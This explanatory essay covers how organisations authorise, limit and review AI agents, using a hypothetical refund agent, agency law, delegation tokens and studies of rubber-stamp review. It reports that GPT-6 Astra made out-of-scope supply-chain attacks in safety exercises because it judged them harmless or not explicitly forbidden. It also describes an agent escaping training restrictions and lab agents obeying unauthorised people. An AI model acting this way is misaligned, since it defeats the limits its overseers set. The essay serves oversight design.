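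Outside testers had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute put models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others depend on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In some runs, Astra attacked even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

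The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it acknowledged that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might follow the rules more carefully, or break them because it thinks no one can get hurt.

These tests avoided two of the difficulties with the refund agent. The testers had written down what was in scope, so they could tell when an action fell outside it, and the behaviour was common. If it occurred in 29.2% of runs, it would be absent from all of ten independent runs only about 3% of the time. That rises to 52% of the time at a rate of 6.3%, and 99.5% at the refund agent's rate of 1 in 2,000. Eastern Eye also reports no attacks by GPT-5.5, but the institute ran fewer tests on that model, so that result is weaker evidence than it appears.

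### Testing what a system must not do

Most tests check that a system does its job. To find overreach, testers need to try cases where the right action is to stop, refuse or ask. For the refund agent, they could submit requests on days 30, 31, 34 and 90, add a sad story or a threat, or have the customer claim that a manager has already agreed. On day 30 the agent may pay if the request otherwise meets the policy. In the later cases it should pass the request on and pay nothing. The testers should check the payment system itself, because the agent might promise to consult the manager and then pay anyway.

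Choosing cases in this way also makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests are late and the agent wrongly pays 5 of them, or 1 in 10. A random suite of 500 cases would contain only two or three late requests, whereas a suite of 30 late requests would catch at least one failure about 96% of the time. A random suite would need about 6,000 cases to include that many late requests. Wang finds a similar result for calibration, which auditors can measure more precisely if they choose their test cases as they go than if they take whatever cases arrive.

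The gain from targeted testing depends on suspecting the right category of failure. Testing an agent on thirty late requests would not reveal that it also pays customers twice when they write from two email addresses. Random cases are inefficient but remain useful for finding failures that nobody has imagined.

### Trial runs and staged release

In a trial run alongside the old process, the agent decides on real requests, but its decisions have no effect. Employees continue to handle the same requests, and the retailer uses their decisions as the standard for judging the agent's. One week would cover 10,000 requests, and the chance that none of them produced a late refund would be under 1%.

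Employees' decisions are an imperfect standard for testing the agent. If employees have quietly been paying late requests for years, the agent will agree with them and nobody will see a problem. If they are inconsistent, someone may have to read 200 disagreements a week to find 5 late refunds. A trial run also can't reveal a failure caused by feedback, because the agent's approvals in the trial don't send anyone money and so don't bring in grateful reviews.

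Staged release can reveal such a failure because the agent's decisions take effect for a small share of requests before the retailer extends its use to the rest. This limits the initial damage but slows the collection of evidence. If the agent handles 5% of requests, it makes 500 decisions a week and takes 12 weeks to reach 6,000. At 1%, it would take more than a year. The retailer also has to compare those decisions with the policy before expanding the release, because a late refund is no easier to notice in the first stage than in the last.

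Someone also has to be ready to stop the system. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A refund agent working around the clock would make about 150 decisions between the alert and the end of the run.

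### Starbucks' stock-counting tool

Starbucks' withdrawn stock-counting tool did well in controlled tests but poorly in cafés. Employees pointed a tablet at the shelves, and software from the start-up NomadGo counted the products. Reuters reporter Cunningham writes that the tool had been in testing for years before chief executive Brian Niccol deployed it across North America. According to The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot*, the tool had reached all 11,300 company-operated cafés there by the end of September 2025.

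Starbucks's AI inventory tool was 99% accurate in controlled tests, according to GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool*. If that rate applied per product and each café counted 300 products, one count across the chain would still produce about 34,000 wrong entries.

In one café, The Next Web reports, the camera picked up a reflection in a steel fridge and counted five cartons of oat milk as ten. NomadGo's chief executive said that seasonal cups and limited-time packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, and that his developers sometimes learned of new items only once they were on the shelves. A short trial in a few cafés might have exposed the reflections, but it would have had to run through a change of season to expose the packaging problem.

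The company's early measure of success would not have exposed either problem. Restaurant Business' *Starbucks managers can now count inventory using AI* quotes Starbucks' chief technology officer as saying at launch that the tool was already in thousands of cafés and that they now counted stock eight times more often. That figure measures how often cafés count, not how accurately, and counting more often does not give a café better information if the counts are wrong.

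Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, said the wrong counts also affected deliveries, because a café received too little of a product when the tool overcounted it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). He also said the tool had become less accurate over time. This is one employee's impression, and Starbucks had claimed in February 2026 that the tool improved product availability.

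Regular hand counts in a sample of cafés would have helped settle the matter. But The Next Web reports that when poor Wi-Fi erased a Texas store manager's automated count, her superiors had already ruled out counting by hand, so the café had no usable figure.

The tool may have failed for reasons besides inaccuracy. People who worked on it also blamed a Starbucks computer system from the 1990s, and NomadGo's chief executive attributed the cancellation to a change in leadership and strategy. Starbucks first said it wanted to standardise counting and later said the tool "fell short". On 18 May 2026 it told baristas to go back to counting by hand.

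## What it means to authorise an automated decision

A test can show that the refund agent pays on day 34, but not whether anyone allowed it to. For that, the retailer has to establish who authorised the agent and what they authorised it to do.

A complete authorisation names the authoriser, the kind of decision, the limits, the period and the person who can withdraw it. For the refund agent it might read: "The head of customer service allows the refund agent to refund orders of up to £200, to the card used for the purchase, within 30 days of delivery, from 1 April to 30 June. She or the duty manager can withdraw this at any time." Without the dates, the authorisation could remain in force after the reason for it had ended. If it named nobody who could withdraw it, an employee who noticed a problem would not know whom to call.

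The authoriser can pass on only authority that she holds. If the head of customer service may approve refunds of up to £100, she cannot authorise the agent to pay £200. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, similarly describe a grant to an agent as part of the user's own authority, given under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. They add that authority for one step does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a customer's address to find her order does not allow the refund agent to send the address to another company.

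### Approving a release, a kind of decision or a single decision

When people at the retailer say someone "approved the agent", they could mean several things. An executive approves the agent's release when she agrees that it is ready to go live. A manager approves a kind of decision when he allows the agent to refund any order that meets stated conditions. An employee approves a single decision when she reads one customer's request and tells the agent to pay.

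People often mistake approval of the release for approval of a kind of decision. Suppose the executive signed a form that read "Refund agent approved for launch". She had seen the test results and the cost, and she assumed the refund policy would apply. The engineers took her signature as permission to connect the agent to the payment software, which can refund orders of any age. When the late refunds are discovered, the engineers can truthfully say that she approved the agent. But the form doesn't specify which refunds the agent may pay, and nobody decided that it could pay them on day 34.

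People can also read too much into a single approval. A manager who approves a late refund for a customer who was in hospital has not authorised the agent to refund the next customer who gives the same reason.

US law makes a similar distinction in its rules on loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of the law that American courts often follow, allows a principal (the person an agent acts for) to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. The executive's launch form would fail that test because it specifies neither.

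*Agentic AI Part II*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that an AI agent might also gain implied authority if a user repeatedly lets it perform a category of tasks without intervening. If the retailer's manager read the late refunds every week and let them stand, the retailer would struggle to claim that it had not allowed them. If nobody noticed the refunds, a year without objections is not evidence of what the retailer would have allowed.

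### How permission comes to exceed authority

AI agents often accumulate permissions because someone grants access for an exception and never withdraws it. Suppose a postal strike in January delays returns, so the retailer allows refunds up to 60 days after delivery and an engineer removes the 30-day check from the agent's payment connection. In February the manager tells her staff that the old limit is back, but nobody restores the check. Under the Restatement, a human agent loses authority once they should realise from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree, but an AI agent keeps its access until someone removes it or it expires.

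An agent can also act after its approval has ended. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may still be waiting to go out when someone withdraws its approval, and that an agent may repeat an operation if it cannot tell whether the first attempt worked. The retailer could therefore pay a refund that the manager cancelled an hour earlier, or pay the same refund twice.

Shared accounts cause a different problem. Suppose the refund agent uses the same payment account as a second agent, which sends goodwill payments to customers with old complaints. The account has to allow payments on old orders for the second agent, so the refund agent can make them too. The payment provider's records may also show only the account, so the retailer cannot tell which agent paid. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recommends separate, short-lived credentials with narrow access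 for each run of an agent.

Permission can spread further when one agent passes a task to another. The refund agent might ask a second agent to assess a photograph of damaged goods and give it the login for the whole order system. The Restatement lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, but software can hand over a login without anyone having considered whether it should. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. The second agent may still keep working after the first has changed its plan, so someone has to be able to stop both.

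That is harder if the second agent belongs to a courier company. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that an organisation can control the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. The retailer can switch off its own agent, but it would have to rely on a contract or shared rules to stop the courier's.

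An agent may also take instructions from people who have no authority over it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a laboratory. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual computers. Some followed instructions from people other than the person who controlled them, and some disclosed sensitive information. The study does not measure how often agents do this, because the researchers were looking for failures and reported selected cases, including some unsuccessful attacks. But those cases show why a customer's message saying "your manager has agreed" should not count as the manager's approval.

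A vague goal leaves the agent to choose how to achieve it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a hypothetical agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The retailer would run a similar risk if it told its agent to "resolve refund requests quickly". Paying a late request is quicker than passing it to the manager, so the goal favours the decision that the policy forbids.

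### What agency law offers as a model

Under the Restatement, a person acting on another's behalf has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what that other person (the principal) has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. The principal need not have mentioned the act.

Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions. Implied authority has limits. In a teaching text on Open Casebook, it covers a mechanic's choice of socket to repair some brakes, but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

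Under the same test, a clerk who had read the refund policy could not reasonably believe that the retailer wanted her to pay an ordinary request on day 34. But she might reasonably believe that she could pay the request about the order in two parcels, because it was late by one delivery date and on time by the other.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this ostensible authority and adds the requirement that the third party relied on the belief. Suppose the refund agent, in a chat window on the retailer's website, promises a customer a refund on day 34 and she posts the goods back. If the same rules applied to software, the retailer might have to honour the promise even though it had never allowed the agent to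 make it. The customer's case would be weaker if a notice above the chat window said that only a manager could approve late refunds.

A decision that the company did not authorise internally can therefore still bind it to a customer. Withdrawing the agent's authority does not by itself prevent this, because apparent authority lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the agent is authorised. If the head of customer service withdraws the authorisation on Monday but the chat window stays open until Friday, customers may still rely on what the agent tells them.

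Ratification is the later acceptance of an unauthorised act, which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, guidance for juries from a US federal appeals court, requires a conscious decision to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case about unlawful advertising by text message. One of the companies sued had an agency relationship with the sender, but the court found that the company had not ratified the messages, because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

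The retailer likewise could not have ratified late refunds that nobody had noticed. A manager who signs a weekly summary of 10,000 successful decisions does not ratify the late refunds, because the summary does not mention them. She could ratify them once someone gave her a list of all five. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, explains that a principal who knows the material facts can ratify an act by approving it, by trying to take advantage of it or by waiting too long to object.

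### Where the model fits software badly

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent under the common law, though some scholars disagree. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot consent. They also point out that agency law relies on penalties. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay or become personally liable for a deal, but the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a program.

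The test for actual authority is also hard to apply to an AI model, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. It is unclear what reasonable belief would mean for a model, and a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it acted. The retailer could instead ask what a competent clerk with the same instructions and information would have understood. This keeps the test's reasonableness standard without requiring anyone to decide whether software has beliefs.

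The retailer also has to write down more for software than it would for a clerk. A human agent's duty of loyalty covers much that the principal never spells out, and most clerks would guess that they should not pay someone twice. The retailer needs limits on the software that work even when the model's output is wrong.

Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to identify the problems to prevent, and look to engineering for ways to prevent them. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the order, so the interface between the two can enforce limits that a human agent might ignore. They argue that this control can be stronger than the threat of penalties. But the control works only if someone has built the right limit into the interface, which the retailer has not done.

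### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a service to check who authorised an agent and what they authorised it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let someone, for example, give a calendar app access to an airline itinerary. Their design adds to the usual login a set of signed digital records, called tokens:

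- The user's ID token identifies the person who is delegating.
- The agent's ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the two. It can state what the agent may do, when the authority expires and where a service can check whether the person has revoked it.

The head of customer service would log in to an identity provider and register the refund agent there. She would then sign a delegation token for it. When the agent requested a refund, the payment system would check the signatures, the expiry date and whether the request fell within the scope of the token. The token can also include an address for audit records, so an investigator can later trace the payment to the person who delegated the authority.

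South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "answer refund requests", from limits on resources, such as which databases the agent may open. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. Tasks are easier to describe in plain language, but phrases such as "sensitive data" are open to interpretation. South and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI model translate a written instruction into precise access rules, which a person then reviews and corrects. The agent can ask a person about cases that the rules neither allow nor forbid.

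The wording of a token's scope matters more than its signature. If the scope is only "create refunds", the agent can use a valid, signed and unexpired token to pay a refund 34 days after delivery, despite the retailer's 30-day limit. To prevent that, the retailer has to write the limit into the scope and give the payment system the delivery date. The signature proves who delegated the authority, but not that she was entitled to delegate it.

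South and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the proposal. The model may mistranslate the instruction, and the reviewer may miss the error. Instructions can go out of date, a service may fail to enforce the rules, and the identity provider can see which services the agent uses. South and colleagues leave testing how reliably models translate instructions to later work.

### The autonomy authorisation record

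Raftari proposes a record that would cover more of the circumstances an agent works in. He designed it for cybersecurity tests, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside their authorised scope in 2026. Its fields need only small changes to suit the retailer.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | Refund eligible orders up to 30 days after delivery; pass all other requests to the manager |
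| Model and version | The exact version that the retailer tested in March |
| Evaluator (in Raftari's setting, whoever runs the test) | The customer service department, which runs the agent |
| Approved targets | The retailer's own orders and the cards customers used to pay for them |
| Tools and credentials | Order look-up, refunds of up to £200 and customer email, through accounts that no other agent uses |
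| Network routes | The order database, payment provider and mail server only |
| Duration | 1 April to 30 June 2026 |
| Budget | No more than £350,000 in refunds a week |
| Monitoring coverage | A daily comparison of every refund date with its delivery date |
| Stop conditions | Any refund after day 30, or a second refund on the same item |
| Responsible roles | The head of customer service authorises; the duty manager can stop the agent; a named engineer maintains the limits; a named incident lead contacts affected customers |

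The executive's launch form would have supplied the model and perhaps the starting date, but left most of the record's other fields blank. The record would also have limited the damage. At five late refunds a week, the first would have occurred after about a day and a half on average, and the next daily comparison would have stopped the agent.

A signed record does not control anything by itself, so Raftari adds a check that runs before each action, outside the agent. In simplified notation, for a proposed action *a*:

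Allow(*a*) = P × R × K × V

P is 1 if the action is of a permitted type, R is 1 if the resource is on the approved list, K is 1 if the estimated risk is below a set threshold, and V is 1 if the authorisation is still valid. Each is otherwise 0, so one failed check blocks the action. If the approved list contains only orders delivered in the last 30 days, the result for the refund on day 34 is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, and the payment system blocks it.

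Raftari does not expect a person to approve every routine action. He wants named people to set the limits, review exceptions and be able to stop the agent. He acknowledges that his framework is conceptual and untested. He hypothesises that limits enforced by software will lead to fewer unauthorised actions than limits written only in plain language. That is plausible, but he does not measure the difference or what the extra controls would cost a business.

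### Lists of what is allowed and lists of what is forbidden

Such a record may seem impossible to complete, because an agent can go wrong in endless ways. A list of forbidden acts doesn't rule out anything its author did not think of. For example, the retailer could forbid late refunds, double refunds and refunds to a stranger's card, and the agent might still refund a gift card that the customer had already spent.

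A list of allowed acts avoids this problem because it can be short. Its author has to describe only the decisions she wants. The retailer lets the agent pay a refund if the order is no more than 30 days old, the refund is no more than £200, it goes to the original card and nobody has already refunded the item. Any request that fails one of these conditions goes to the manager, including requests that nobody foresaw.

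Software outside the agent has to enforce the list. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, a written list did not prevent GPT-6 Astra from making out-of-scope attacks. A payment system that rejects unlisted refunds blocks them even if the model tries to issue them.

The entries also have to be narrow. A list whose only entry was "Resolve refund requests" would allow almost anything. Even narrow entries can allow too much in combination. For example, a customer could claim ten £150 refunds in a week, each under the limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that tracks an agent's earlier actions and budget so that it can reject such combinations. The retailer could similarly cap the total that the agent pays to one customer.

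Lists of allowed acts work better for refunds than for open-ended work. An agent researching a new supplier may need to open websites that nobody could have named in advance, so a strict list would make it nearly useless. The retailer could let that agent read widely but limit the messages it sends and the money it spends to what a list allows. Prohibitions are still useful as exceptions to an allowed act, such as blocking refunds on an account that the fraud team is investigating.

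The main drawback of a list of allowed acts is the work it creates for people. If 300 of the 10,000 weekly requests fit no entry and each takes the manager three minutes, they will take her 15 hours a week. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start to approve them without reading them properly. The retailer can reduce the number by adding entries to the list. If the manager approves nearly every late request from customers who were in hospital, the head of customer service can add an entry for those requests, with its own time limit and a requirement for proof. The agent will then have authority to pay them.

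## When human review counts as a check

Under a list of allowed acts, unusual requests go to a manager, and the retailer also has a reviewer who looks at the agent's ordinary decisions. Either person is a safeguard only if they could recognise a wrong decision and stop it. If the reviewer would have approved a refund whatever the request said, the retailer can learn nothing about the refund from her approval.

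### What a reviewer needs

Suppose it takes three minutes to check a refund properly. The reviewer opens the order, finds the delivery date, reads the customer's message and compares both with the policy. If she has less than three minutes, she has to skip a step.

The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence. If her screen shows only the agent's summary, "Eligible refund, £40", she can't learn that the request came on day 34, however long she studies it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also write the explanation people use to judge that action. The delivery date should therefore come from the order database, not the agent.

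The reviewer has to be competent to judge what she sees. She needs to know the 30-day limit to notice that day 34 is too late, and she needs to know more than that limit to judge the order that arrived in two parcels.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a refund before the money leaves. A "reject" button is not enough. If approving takes one click, refusing takes a form and a supervisor's signature, and the retailer judges her by how many refunds she clears, she will rarely refuse. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware describes employees who face a long queue with little explanation and "just click through".

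Daria Hvizdalova, who heads AI adoption at the software company Make, suggested to ITPro that people who approve 99% of an AI system's proposals are probably a rubber stamp. That test would mislead the retailer, whose agent is right 1,999 times in 2,000. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of the agent's refunds, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. The retailer would learn more by adding invented late requests to the reviewer's queue and counting how many she stops.

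### The responsibility vacuum

In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (January 2026), Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review of this kind must fail once there are enough decisions. They mainly discuss software companies where AI agents write code, automated checks test it and an employee approves it. They extend the argument to any field in which a system makes many decisions and people must approve each one.

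The argument depends on two definitions. A person or other entity has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to trigger it, the decision is irreversible or binds outsiders, and the organisation recognises them as the one who decides. They can have authority without understanding the decision. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand the decision well enough to justify holding them responsible for it. This means working out what went into it, how the system reached the result and how it might have gone wrong. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the evidence, so even an expert can lack it.

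A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. In the paper's notation, for a decision D and any entity E:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A decision was made, but no one had both the authority and the capacity to make it. The late refunds fit this definition. The policy gives the decision to the manager, but she never sees the request, so she has the authority but not the capacity.

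Romanchuk and Bondar explain how a vacuum arises by comparing G, the rate at which the system generates decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully check them. Suppose the retailer now requires its reviewer to approve every refund decision before it takes effect. If each check takes three minutes, she can do 20 an hour, so H is 800 in a 40-hour week. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, so G is 12.5 times H. If she approves them all anyway, she has an average of 14.4 seconds for each.

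While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and the organisation can fairly attribute it to her. As G rises above H, she has less time for each decision. Once G exceeds τH, where τ (tau) is a threshold that depends on the work, the reviewer and her tools, she no longer has the minimum time needed to understand a decision. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as a sudden change of regime rather than a gradual decline. She then relies on substitutes such as a green tick, which they call ritual review. The log records the same approval whether or not she understood the decision.

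They hold that this follows under five conditions:

- The system can generate decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
- Each decision needs a recorded human approval.
- Nobody is responsible for decisions as a batch.
- The organisation puts speed ahead of careful checking.
- Authority attaches to each decision and not to the batch or the system.

They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, and give payments as an example.

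Companies often add automated checks after a failure, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more checks makes real review rarer. A tick takes less effort to read than the evidence behind it, so a reviewer short of time reads the ticks. As this becomes a habit, reviewers stop opening the evidence, which lowers H further. If the retailer's screen gained ticks for "card matches", "address matches" and "item returned", a reviewer with 14.4 seconds would probably look at those, although none of them compares the refund date with the delivery date.

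### Problems with the argument

The paper contains no measurements, and its examples are schematic. It states that its conclusion needs no empirical validation because it follows from the assumptions, and that τ needs no calibration because the argument requires only that some threshold exists. This makes the claim safe but not very useful. Most managers would agree that one person can't check a million refunds a week. The retailer needs to know whether one person can check 1,000 or 3,000, and the paper doesn't explain how to find out, because it treats meaningful checking as a standard to meet without saying how to measure it.

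The sudden change also assumes that the reviewer divides her time evenly among the decisions. She could instead check 800 properly and let the other 9,200 through unread. The share she understands would then fall gradually as volume grew, to 8% at 10,000 decisions. Most refunds would still go unchecked, but this would be much better than glancing at all 10,000. If she chose the 800 at random, she would have a 34% chance of finding at least one of the five late refunds in a given week, and a 92% chance within six weeks.

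The claim about automated checks mixes up whether anyone understands a decision with whether bad decisions are stopped. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that such checks correctly test what they were written to test, but object that nobody then understands the decision. Even so, a check that compared the two dates would stop all five late refunds, which a person with 14.4 seconds per case would be unlikely to do. Extra checks could also free the reviewer to concentrate on what software can't judge, or they could make her less careful. Finding out which would require observation.

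The conclusion depends most on people approving decisions one at a time. If the head of customer service authorises refunds of a specified kind and is responsible for how the agent handles them, the third and fifth conditions no longer hold. Someone then has to understand the rule and know whether the agent follows it, without having to understand each of the 10,000 decisions.

### What happened to review when output doubled

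Software companies are a good place to test the argument because their tools record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has accepted. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the company accepted most of them.

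The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

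The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This is some evidence that H is fixed, since considered reviews did not increase with demand. The evidence is indirect because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or may comment on a trivial point.

The company let about a third of changes through without any human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically. Romanchuk and Bondar would predict that people sign everything, which doesn't quite match. AI review spread as human review shrank, which fits the claim about automated checks, but the growing workload could have caused both.

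Where people did review AI-written code, they seem to have taken the task seriously. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, showed no sign of trouble at the company, falling slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers opened a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect a general rise in activity rather than more mistakes to repair.

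These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show quality held up. The company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, the revert share can fall simply because total output grows, and neither measure captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain. A change is also reverted only if someone notices the fault. If the retailer tracked quality by the number of refunds it later reversed, the five late refunds would not be counted.

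The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar weakening of review across 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate. Comments on other code had fallen to 46%, so the decline extends beyond code that reviewers knew was AI-assisted.

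Studies of other projects report different rates of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written changes. Projects that skipped reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that they chose what to review based on risk. Review can therefore recover as agents become common, at least where people decide which changes need it.

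### Automation bias

With another dozen reviewers, the retailer would have enough time for every refund, but having time doesn't ensure that reviewers check each one. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten right and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

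| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The study was small and involved a difficult visual judgement. A reviewer who can see the delivery date only has to count 34 days from it, so she should do better. But nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, whereas the retailer's reviewer, checking 800 random decisions a week, would see a late refund only about once every two and a half weeks. The decisions she saw in between would lead her to expect the agent to be right.

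Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it, and that an interruption helps only if it makes them think. Reviewers would probably click through an extra "Are you sure?" prompt without thinking. The retailer could instead show the reviewer the order and the policy and ask for her decision before revealing the agent's.

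### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, a large US health insurer, is the subject of the best-known allegation that reviewers decided cases without reading them. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, written for the news organisation ProPublica, that the company's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." The doctors worked from the results of a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

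Patients then sued. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), citing ProPublica, alleges that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that rate, all the denials would have taken about 100 hours. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had 9.6 seconds per claim. ProPublica and the patients' law firm concluded that doctors could work that fast only by confirming the system's decisions in bulk.

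If the allegations are true, these doctors had authority and medical training but neither the time nor the evidence for a review. Axios also reports that customers won about 80% of their appeals against denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong.

Cigna disputes the account. In a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

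No court has decided who is right. In spring 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case continue. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but allowed the patients to rewrite them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx (Courthouse News).

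On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). In August, both sides had proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and the patients reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), is under way in Connecticut.

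### The moral crumple zone

Romanchuk and Bondar expect an investigation of a bad approval to become circular. The reviewer points to the automated checks, but those checks relied on the agent's own report that it had finished the task. In practice, organisations often end the investigation with the reviewer because her name is on the approval.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

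One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, even though a control-room light had led them to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, and the word "success" in the retailer's log has the same weakness.

The retailer's reviewer could easily end up in this position. Her name is on 10,000 approvals a week, five of them for refunds that broke the policy, and a manager looking for whoever let them through will find her first. But Wilczek's rule for such cases, quoted by ITPro, is that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The reviewer didn't set the volume, design the screen or decide that one person was enough.

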